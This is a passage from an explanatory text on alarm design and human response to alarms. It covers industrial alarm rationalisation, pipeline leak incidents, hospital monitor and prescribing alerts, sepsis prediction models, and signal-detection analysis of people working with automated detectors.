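Plants try to meet these limits through alarm rationalisation, in which engineers and operators review every alarm. For each one, they first ask what the operator should do when it sounds. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal should not be an alarm, though the system can still log it. If a response is necessary, the team records the likely cause, the correct action, the consequences of inaction and the time available. It then sets the alarm's priority by how severe the consequences are and how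 soon they would follow.

The time available also determines the threshold. Suppose a tank overflows at ten metres and its level rises by two centimetres a minute. If an operator needs 15 minutes to stop the flow, the alarm must sound at 9.7 metres or below. A much lower threshold would trigger the alarm during normal filling, while a higher one could produce an accurate warning too late to prevent a spill.

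Reviewing alarms individually cannot prevent every alarm flood, because 50 alarms that are useful on their own may still sound together. Engineers also program the system to suppress alarms that follow predictably from a known event, such as a low-flow alarm after an operator deliberately stops a pump. Short delays can prevent an alarm from sounding repeatedly when a reading hovers around the alarm threshold. Both methods reduce false or redundant alarms, but they can hide a real fault if the designers misunderstood the situation.

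Researchers have also begun to compare complete control-room designs. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 volunteers handle three emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Some volunteers saw colour-coded priorities and others saw all alarms in white. The group with priorities and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. These ratings don't measure how well the volunteers handled the emergencies, which the researchers left to a later analysis.

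### Explaining away a real leak

Operators can dismiss a real alarm because they have another plausible explanation for it, even when they have hours to investigate. On 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Leak alarms sounded in the company's control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The staff attributed them to column separation, which occurs when pressure falls so low that a pocket of vapour forms in the pipe. Column separation was a known cause of false alarms because it makes the leak-detection calculations unreliable.

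The next morning, they started the pipeline twice to fill the supposed gap. The pressure did not recover as expected, and more leak alarms sounded. After an earlier spill, the company had adopted a rule that controllers must shut down a pipeline if they could not resolve a column separation within ten minutes, but the staff did not apply it. They learned of the rupture more than 17 hours after it happened, when an employee of a gas company phoned to report oil on the ground. The NTSB estimated that 840,000 gallons of oil had escaped, 81% of it during the two restarts.

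The staff's explanation was difficult to disprove because a rupture can also cause column separation. As oil drains out, the pressure falls and vapour forms, so low pressure and missing oil did little to distinguish the two explanations. A better test was whether the pipe would fill within a reasonable time. The ten-minute rule made that test compulsory. The pipe failed it, but the staff kept pumping, which made the spill larger.

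The crew of an offshore pipeline in San Pedro Bay, California, made a similar mistake in October 2021. Ships' anchors had struck the pipeline that January, and it later cracked and leaked. The leak-detection system produced eight alarms over more than 13 hours. The controllers suspected a communications fault, and the company later said the system had indicated a leak at the offshore platform, where the crew could see none. The controllers repeatedly shut down and restarted the pipeline. About 25,000 gallons of oil escaped, and the NTSB concluded that following the company's leak procedure would have greatly reduced the spill.

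The crew cross-checked the system by checking the platform, but this tested only whether oil was leaking there. The system could still be right that there was a leak but wrong about its location, as with a miscue on a baggage image.

Both control rooms had time to stop the flow while they investigated. A needless shutdown would have cost money, but restarting a broken pipeline released more oil. When checking takes hours, the most important decision may be whether to keep the process running in the meantime.

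### What investigators can establish afterwards

Accident investigators can often show exactly when an alarm sounded, who could hear it and what happened next. Recordings made at the time are especially valuable. In the Marshall case, control centre staff discussed column separation before they knew about the spill, so they did not invent that explanation later to defend themselves. The Washington controller recalled noticing the conflict during a scan, but this is weaker evidence because he said so after the collision.

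Investigators know how a decision turned out, which makes it harder for them to judge how reasonable it was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events. Those who had been told the outcome rated it as more probable than those who had not, even when asked to judge as if they did not know it. An alarm that investigators know to be true can likewise seem more convincing to them than it did to an operator who had seen it many times without an accident.

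The NTSB attributed the Washington tower supervisor's reduced alertness partly to complacency. It had direct evidence that he had worked for hours without a break and did not recall the conflict alert, but it inferred complacency without measuring it separately. His failure to recognise the risk could also reflect fatigue or the demands of the job.

As with the Royal Majesty, an accident does not show how often the same behaviour ends safely. Suppose controllers dismiss 1,000 leak alarms as column separation and are wrong about one. Investigators will examine the one that caused a spill, but an employer deciding whether to change the rule also needs to know about the other 999, including what shutting down each time would have cost. Radar recordings of TCAS commands provide this kind of information because they include crews who ignored a command and landed safely.

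## Patient monitors and prescribing alerts in hospitals

When a patient's monitor sounds, the nurse is often in another patient's room and has to leave that patient to check the alarm. Doctors mostly get alerts as messages on a computer screen, which appear when they prescribe a drug or when software predicts that a patient is getting worse. Researchers usually measure how quickly nurses reach the bedside and how often doctors override the messages, but neither measure is enough by itself to judge whether the response was right.

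### How a bedside monitor produces alarms

An intensive care monitor records breathing, blood pressure, the heart's electrical activity (through electrodes on the chest) and blood oxygen (through a clip on the finger). Many of its alarms go off when a single measurement stays above or below a set limit for a few seconds, even if the other measurements show that the patient is well.

Patient monitors often use the hospital's default alarm limits. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The default upper limit was 130. Over six days the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for the high rate and 15,296 for the rhythm, about 211 an hour. A nurse could have raised the limit and changed the rhythm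 alarm to a silent message, but nobody did.

Movement also causes false alarms by disturbing the electrical signal. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can produce a trace that looks like a life-threatening rhythm. In one such case, six of the monitor's seven heart signals showed the false rhythm and the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen displays just two signals, and the normal one was not among them, so the alarm would have looked correct to a nurse who checked it against the screen.

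A single spell of slow heart rate can set off several duplicate alarms. The monitor can calculate heart rate from the chest electrodes, the finger clip and a pressure line in an artery, each with its own limits, and it has a separate alarm for a slow rhythm.

### A month in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. Monitors for 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear about 16 an hour, above the manageable maximum of 12 per operator in industrial standards.

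Four nurse scientists then used all seven heart signals and other records to judge 12,671 audible alarms of six types. They found that 88.8% were false.

| Alarm | Number | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, abnormal rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
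| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow, abnormal rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 45% of these alarms because the monitor had trouble detecting that person's weak heart signals. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

A true alarm may also require no action. Guidelines do not recommend drugs for ventricular tachycardia that lasts less than 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, only 12 of the true tachycardia alarms were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds. That is about one in 320 of all the tachycardia alarms, but all 12 episodes, which occurred in six patients, were life-threatening. The study did not look for dangerous rhythms that the monitors missed, so it cannot show how many true alarms a hospital would lose by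 raising the thresholds.

### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours to find out whether useless alarms slow nurses down (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, 2015). They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 13% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on an ordinary ward. They then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room.

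| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

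Nurses responded more slowly after more nonactionable alarms, and the trend was statistically significant in both places. On the ward, however, the typical response was no slower after 80 or more alarms than after a few. The difference there came from the slowest responses, some of which took about an hour. Nurses may have been choosing which alarms to leave, or they may sometimes have been busy elsewhere.

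The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A restless but stable child may set off dozens of alarms, and a nurse who knows this has good reason not to hurry. An earlier study of adults after orthopaedic surgery was similarly ambiguous. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) reports that nurses in that study took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds to respond to the others. But response times were not associated with the number of false alarms, although they should have been if false alarms caused the slower responses.

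Bonafide's group then ran a larger study of 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit, adjusting for several other factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. This time, nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, but other circumstances made a large difference.

| Circumstance | Adjusted median response | Comparison |
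|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 for other alarms |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 with more than two |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 with more |
| Earlier alarm from the child had needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 if none had |
| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 with family there |

Most of these differences make sense if nurses estimate how likely an alarm is to matter. A parent at the bedside can call for help, and a child who has already needed treatment may need it again. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. There were so few of these alarms that the average is weak evidence about how nurses respond to the rare one they misjudge. Nurses also became slightly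 slower with each hour of a shift, possibly because of tiredness, accumulated exposure to alarms or growing familiarity with the patients.

Later papers often overstate this evidence. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites the 2014 and 2015 studies for the claim that a cry-wolf effect measurably slows responses to true events. Drew and colleagues did not time responses, and nearly all the alarms that Bonafide and colleagues timed on the ward needed no action.

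### Where the death figures come from

Articles on hospital alarms often say that alarm problems killed 566 patients in the United States. The figure comes from *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. It counts alarm-related deaths reported to a Food and Drug Administration database on medical devices over the five and a half years from January 2005 to June 2010. The organisation's press release, *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals*, gives the period as four years.

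The Joint Commission also received 98 reports from January 2009 to June 2012, 80 of which involved deaths. Hospitals submit most of these reports voluntarily, so the true number of incidents is probably higher. The Joint Commission warns against using its reports to estimate frequency or trends.

Staff becoming used to alarms did not cause all of these deaths. In the 98 reports, the contributing factors included alarms that someone had wrongly turned off (36), a missing or inadequate alarm system (30), alarms that staff could not hear everywhere (25) and improper settings (21). A report could list several factors. The alert calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it.

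Hospital staff who get too many alarms may switch them off, and then they have no alarm to respond to in an emergency. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a case in which staff completely silenced the heart monitor alarms of a man recovering from a heart attack. Nobody checked on him for about four hours, and then a nurse found him dead.

### Drug warnings and the doctors who override them

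When a doctor enters a prescription, software compares it with the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If the software finds a conflict, it shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert. The record may list an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken safely, or the doctor may accept the risk of an interaction between two drugs and order blood tests to watch for harm. In a 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues, doctors in outpatient clinics overrode about 53% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged a sample of these overrides and considered about half of them appropriate, so the override rate alone does not show how often doctors were wrong to dismiss an alert.

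| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has a recorded allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the allergy and kidney alerts as the same problem. The allergy alerts mostly interrupted doctors unnecessarily, so the hospital should narrow them or correct its allergy records. The kidney alerts were usually justified, and removing them because doctors ignored them would be a mistake. The hospital would do better to find out why doctors dismissed them, and perhaps to have the software propose a corrected dose.

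Adrian Wong and colleagues linked overrides of prescribing alerts to harm in a 2018 study of intensive care. Reviewers judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. This comparison may be partly circular, because reviewers who can see that a patient was harmed may be more likely to judge the override inappropriate.

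### A sepsis model that missed most patients

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Hospitals therefore use software that repeatedly calculates a risk score from the patient's record and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold.

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a sepsis prediction model to hundreds of hospitals before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. They found that the model had an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning a 63% probability that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score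 than a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. In the standard version of signal detection theory, the model's result corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, compared with more than 2 for the explosives detectors at airports.

At the threshold the researchers tested, the Epic Sepsis Model alerted staff to a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

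The timing matters because a model can score well by flagging patients whom doctors have already begun to treat. Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, showed this with the Epic model in 2024. Its area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was close to chance when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, a test for infection.

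Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92. It still found a low positive predictive value and many alerts, as one would expect because sepsis is rare. If 5% of patients develop sepsis and a model with an area of 0.87 is set to catch 80% of them, the standard theory predicts that it would also sound for about 23% of the other patients, and that only about 16% of its alerts would be right.

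### Comparing patients by how their doctors responded

An accurate alert helps patients only if it changes their treatment. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a system that had monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis who had set off an alert before receiving antibiotics. After adjustment for the patients' condition, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk. It also reports that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system.

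All these patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation, rather than alerts with no alerts. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and may have confirmed those for patients who were easier to diagnose and more likely to survive anyway.

For example, suppose the alert has no effect. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the alerts for these patients. The other 500 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk of death, and clinicians quickly confirm 40% of the alerts for them. Mortality would then be 13.3% among patients whose alerts were quickly confirmed and 17.5% among the rest, a difference of 4.2 percentage points. Adams and colleagues' adjustment would remove this difference only to the extent that the hospital records included what the clinicians saw. The bias could also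 be in the opposite direction if clinicians responded fastest to the patients closest to death.

### Sepsis alerts in trials and hospital practice

A trial avoids this problem by assigning alerts at random. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two such trials. In one, 598 patients with sepsis in an American emergency department received either standard care or an early warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The flag and message cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients in that group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The pharmacist's involvement may account for much of the improvement, since the trial did not test the flag alone.

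In a Thai hospital, a machine learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time was already only 50 minutes, which left little delay to remove, and it fell to 46. Neither trial was large enough to detect a modest effect on deaths. A trial would need about 2,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in mortality from 15% to 12%.

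The best evidence on deaths comes from a much larger trial, which Arabi and colleagues published at the end of 2024. They introduced a sepsis alert in random order across 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. Until a ward's turn came, the software recorded alerts without showing them to staff. After adjustment, mortality within 90 days was about 15% lower in relative terms when staff could see the alerts. The alert used a basic rule rather than machine learning, which suggests that a prompt linked to a clear response can help even if the detector is crude.

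Hospitals that only compare deaths before and after introducing an alert can overestimate its benefit. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) examined the records of 718,000 patients in three English hospital groups from 2010 to 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the groups introduced sepsis screening, but they had already been falling. After the researchers allowed for that trend, the reduction remained significant in only two groups.

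Some hospitals now add a second test between the alert and the treatment. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* (2025) describes a medical centre in Louisiana where emergency doctors get access to a further test when the Epic model raises an alert. The test sorts patients into "unlikely", "possible" and "probable" sepsis. Doctors can then check the alert against new evidence instead of rereading the data that produced it.

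### Programmes that reduce monitor alarms

Hospitals have cut monitor alarms substantially by widening the limits that trigger them, delaying alarms for problems that might correct themselves, and replacing worn electrodes. The table gives results from the review by Paine and colleagues.

| Change | Alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower oxygen limit reduced from 90% to 85% after surgery (randomised) | 61% fewer | More low-oxygen episodes of over a minute (6% against 2%) |
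| New electrodes every day | 46% fewer | Not measured |
| Disposable instead of reusable electrode wires (randomised) | 29% fewer signal-failure alarms | No adverse outcomes reported |
| Wider limits and new priorities in a cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Several changes together on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deteriorations |

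The oxygen trial suggests that some brief alarms are useful. Presumably staff had often responded to the 90% alarm by giving oxygen or waking the patient, which prevented a longer fall in oxygen levels. The same researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit, but would also have delayed detection of sudden, severe falls in oxygen.

Only five of the eight programmes that Paine and colleagues reviewed measured safety, and most were too small to detect rare harm. In the San Francisco units, six patients a month had a sustained, treatable tachycardia. If an alarm programme doubled the share of such patients whom staff reached too late, from 2% to 4%, the number would rise from about one and a half to three a year, an increase that no single hospital could distinguish from chance.

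One programme in the review did report better outcomes. It gave every patient on a ward an oxygen monitor with wide limits and delayed alarms, which produced only four alarms per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. But before the programme, most patients on the ward had no continuous monitoring, so the result is better evidence for adding well-chosen alarms than for removing bad ones.

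More recent work has not filled the gap. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites an American study in which adjusting the alarm limits for heart and breathing by 15% cut nonactionable alarms by 43%, apparently without harm. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found that benefits varied between programmes and that few studies examined whether nurses watched patients better or whether the improvements lasted. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) reports a similar trial involving alarms that sound when patients at risk of falling get up. Wards that reduced their use of these alarms did no worse than wards that carried on as usual, though the effect of abolishing them was uncertain.

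### What "alarm fatigue" explains

Alarm fatigue usually means that staff become desensitised by too many alarms, and so respond slowly or not at all. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) points out, but many use questionnaires. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), the scores of 70 German nurses did not differ significantly between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence against the idea that more exposure to alarms simply causes more fatigue, because the group was small and nurses who find alarms exhausting may choose to work less.

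If desensitisation is the cause, nurses should become slower to notice all alarms, including serious ones, and fewer alarms, quieter wards and more distinctive sounds should help. Some nurses do describe desensitisation, and one in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) compared it to building up a tolerance. But another said that when the same alarm had been sounding for days, they would silence it without checking the patient, so they had noticed the alarm and decided that it meant nothing.

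Such a decision may be reasonable, like that of an air traffic controller who dismisses an alert about a conflict already under control. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses used what they knew about the patient to decide how to respond, and considered an intervention necessary in only 7% of cases. If nurses discount alarms for good reasons, training them to answer every alarm would waste time that other patients need. Removing alarms at random wouldn't help much either, because the remaining ones would be no more likely to matter. It would be better to make alarms more accurate or to send nurses more information. In the 2015 study, the message on the nurse's phone gave only a room number and the word "monitor".

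A staff shortage would slow responses even if every alarm were true and nurses believed them all. A nurse with two patients in the San Francisco units would have heard about 187 audible alarms in a 12-hour shift. At one minute each, checking them all would take more than three hours. In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026), nurses said that when short-staffed, they answered the alarms of the most urgent patients first. More nurses or fewer patients per nurse would address this directly, but better training would not.

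The 2017 study's results fit discounting and workload better than desensitisation, since response times depended on the type of alarm and how many patients the nurse had, but not on recent useless alarms. But the study covered one unit in one children's hospital, and nurses with a single patient may also have had the sickest children. A trial that varied false alarms and staffing separately could measure how much each affects response times.

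## How accurately a person and a detector classify together

An operator who has time to consider every alarm still has to combine their own judgement with the detector's output, and both can be wrong. In theory, the pair can be more accurate than either alone. In many experiments, however, people with a good detector are more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the detector alone.

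### The best possible combination

Suppose a screener has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and a detector has a d′ of 2.0. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a bag that misleads one is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. If both report how strong their evidence is, the highest sensitivity they can reach together is

combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

In this example, the pair's combined sensitivity is √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5. If half the bags contain a target and both kinds of error are equally bad, the screener alone would classify 77% of bags correctly, the detector alone 84% and the two together 89%.

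To reach this level, the pair adds the two strengths of evidence for each bag, weighting each by the d′ of the judge that produced it. The exact weights matter little, since equal weights would still give a combined d′ of 2.47.

Most alarms say only yes or no, which discards some of the detector's evidence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a person can gain from such an aid and found a formula that comes close to the exact results:

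combined d′ ≈ √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂)

For the screener and the detector, this gives about 2.3. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. A person with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 with an equally good detector, but only 1.08 with one whose d′ is 0.5. With a detector whose d′ is 2, the pair can reach 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. Assigning someone to check a much better detector therefore improves accuracy very little even if that person uses it perfectly, and can reduce accuracy a lot if they often overrule it.

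### When both make the same mistakes

A person and a detector examining the same image are unlikely to make independent errors. Both may fail to recognise a bomb hidden behind a laptop, or mistake a block of cheese for explosive. In the Spanish study of an AI diagnostic assistant, physicians who were not shown its wrong suggestions still made the same wrong diagnosis 40% of the time.

If r is the correlation between the two judges' evidence among cases of the same kind, the best they can do is

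combined d′ = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2r × d′₁ × d′₂) / (1 − r²)]

The table applies this to the same screener and detector. The last column shows what they would achieve if they weighted their evidence as though their errors were independent.

| Correlation | Best combined d′ | Combined d′ if they assume independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.91 |

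At a correlation of 0.75, the screener adds nothing to the detector's d′ of 2.0. Combining their judgments as if they were independent is less accurate than using the detector alone, because it counts the screener's agreement as new evidence when that agreement mostly repeats what the detector found.

A person whose evidence differs from the detector's can therefore be more useful than a more skilled person with the same evidence as the detector. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend pairing people with detectors only when the two use different information or methods. Otherwise, they recommend giving the whole task to whichever has the higher sensitivity.

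### Which cases the person sees

Workplaces usually have a rule for which cases a person examines and what happens when the person and the detector disagree. Few weigh the strength of the person's evidence against the strength of the detector's. Suppose the person and the detector each have a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent.

If the person reviews only the detector's alarms, a bag is searched only when both flag it. The hit rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the false alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If either can send a bag to a search, the hit rate rises to 99%, because both miss a target only 1% of the time. The false alarm rate also rises, to 19%, because both clear a harmless bag only 81% of the time. Under a third, more expensive rule, both classify every bag, and a second person, just as accurate and independent, settles disagreements. The next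 table shows the results of these rules for 100,000 bags, 100 of which contain a target.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Targets found | Needless searches | Human examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector decides alone | 90% | 10% | 90 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Person reviews only alarms | 81% | 1% | 81 | 999 | 10,080 |
| Either can order a search | 99% | 19% | 99 | 18,981 | 89,920 |
| Second person settles disagreements | 97.2% | 2.8% | 97 | about 2,800 | 118,000 |

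If either the person or the detector can order a search, the person needs to examine only the bags the detector has cleared. Compared with reviewing only alarms, this rule finds 18 more targets but causes 17,982 more needless searches, or 999 for each extra target. It is better only if missing a target is at least 999 times as bad as a needless search, before counting the extra work of examining images.

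Someone who reviews only alarms never sees the bags the detector missed, so they cannot find the targets in them. Even a perfect reviewer would find only 90 of the 100 targets, and one who wrongly dismissed some of those 90 would find fewer. The review does protect passengers whose bags would otherwise be searched, or customers whose accounts would be frozen, because of a false alarm.

A designer can partly compensate by lowering the detector's threshold, so that it catches 98.5% of targets with a false alarm rate of 35%. If the reviewer who checks its alarms is as accurate as before, the pair finds about 89% of targets and orders needless searches for 3.5% of harmless bags. But the reviewer must examine about 35,000 bags instead of 10,000, and only one in about 356 contains a target. The prevalence effect suggests that the reviewer would then miss more than 10% of those targets.

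Zhou tested this arrangement in the simulated subway checkpoint. In one mode, the system hid every image it judged safe, and participants rechecked only the rest. Participants whose system was 70% accurate found this mode unacceptable because it hid 30% of the forbidden items. Those whose system was 90% accurate gave this mode the highest trust ratings of the three tested, although it still hid 10% of the forbidden items. Each group had only six people, and most of the differences in trust were not significant.

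Combining the two helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose that the person finds only five of the detector's ten misses instead of nine, and that half of the person's false alarms are on the same bags as the detector's. If the person reviews only the detector's alarms, the result is 85% hits and 5% false alarms. If either can order a search, it is 95% hits and 15% false alarms. Both give a d′ of about 2.7, only slightly higher than the 2.56 that each has alone.

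### How people use a detector's answer

A person who sees both the evidence and the detector's answer has no fixed rule for combining them. Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that people use two thresholds, a lenient one when the detector sounds and a strict one when it is silent. The ideal distance between the thresholds depends on how accurate the detector is. If it is right for 93% of targets and 93% of non-targets, an alarm multiplies the odds of a target by about 13 and a silence divides them by about 13. The person should therefore need far less evidence of their own to report a target after an alarm than after a silence.

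*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with this ideal and with simpler strategies. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images made of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer before each image appeared. The participants knew how accurate it was and learned after every image whether they had been right.

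Participants classified about 84% of images correctly without the aid and 90% with it. They would have reached 93% by copying its answers, and about 95% by combining its answers with their own judgement in the best way. The table lists the strategies in order of efficiency. The predictions in the third column are for a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3, close to the average in the experiments. The last column shows how far each strategy's predictions exceeded what the participants achieved. Those predictions are based on the participants' own unaided results.

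| Strategy | What the person does | Predicted d′ | Prediction minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds both strengths of evidence, weighted by d′ | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Adds both strengths of evidence equally | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| Two ideal thresholds | Adjusts their own threshold to the aid's answer | 3.3 | 0.69 |
| Either may flag | Reports a target if either suspects one | 3.1 | 0.46 |
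| Deferring to the better judge | Follows whichever is more accurate | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Follows the aid in half of disagreements | 2.4 | −0.27 |

Participants did better than if they had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid, but worse than if they had always gone with whichever of the two was better at the task. Their sensitivity was closest to what probability matching predicts, but they were much less inclined to follow the aid than that strategy predicts.

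Two explanations fitted the data about equally well. Participants may have used two thresholds, as Robinson and Sorkin proposed, but placed them only about half as far apart as they should have. They would then have overruled the aid mainly when their own evidence was strong. Alternatively, each participant may have followed the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however strong their own evidence was, with the share varying widely between people. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the threshold explanation, partly because people are known to adjust thresholds too little in other tasks.

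In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was. Participants could have followed the aid when its evidence was strong and relied on their own judgement when it was weak, but this information did not improve their performance. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, then presented the strength of the evidence in several other ways, including likelihood ratios, words and a visual display. Performance was similar with all of them.

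Results were worse in a more realistic task, even though a dot-counting task with no consequences may give people little reason to think carefully about an aid. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2021), participants searched coloured X-ray images for knives, again with a 93% accurate aid. Their performance was closest to the coin-flip prediction. It stayed about the same in three experiments that varied when the aid gave its answer, how certain participants were about what to look for, and how common the targets were.

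### Good aids and the people who overrule them

Wiczorek and Meyer's simulated quality control task shows both ways of misusing an aid. In the task, 80 students sorted products as faulty or intact. Working alone, they had a d′ of about 1.8. Half then worked with a better aid and half with a worse one. The ideal values in the table come from Meyer and Kuchar's formula.

| Aid's d′ | Ideal d′ of the pair | Actual d′ without feedback | Actual d′ with feedback |
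|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students with the better aid were not significantly more accurate than they had been alone. Feedback after every decision helped them a lot, but they were still slightly less accurate than the aid alone. Students with the worse aid followed it often enough to become less accurate than they had been without it, and feedback did not help. Everyone worked unaided first and then judged 200 products with the aid, so fatigue may explain some of that decline.

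Wiczorek and Meyer expected students to follow the aid when they trusted it more than themselves, but the students' confidence in their own judgement did not predict how much they relied on the aid. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people see working with an aid as teamwork. On this view, people give a poor aid some influence because it is there to help, and sometimes overrule a good one because they feel they should contribute.

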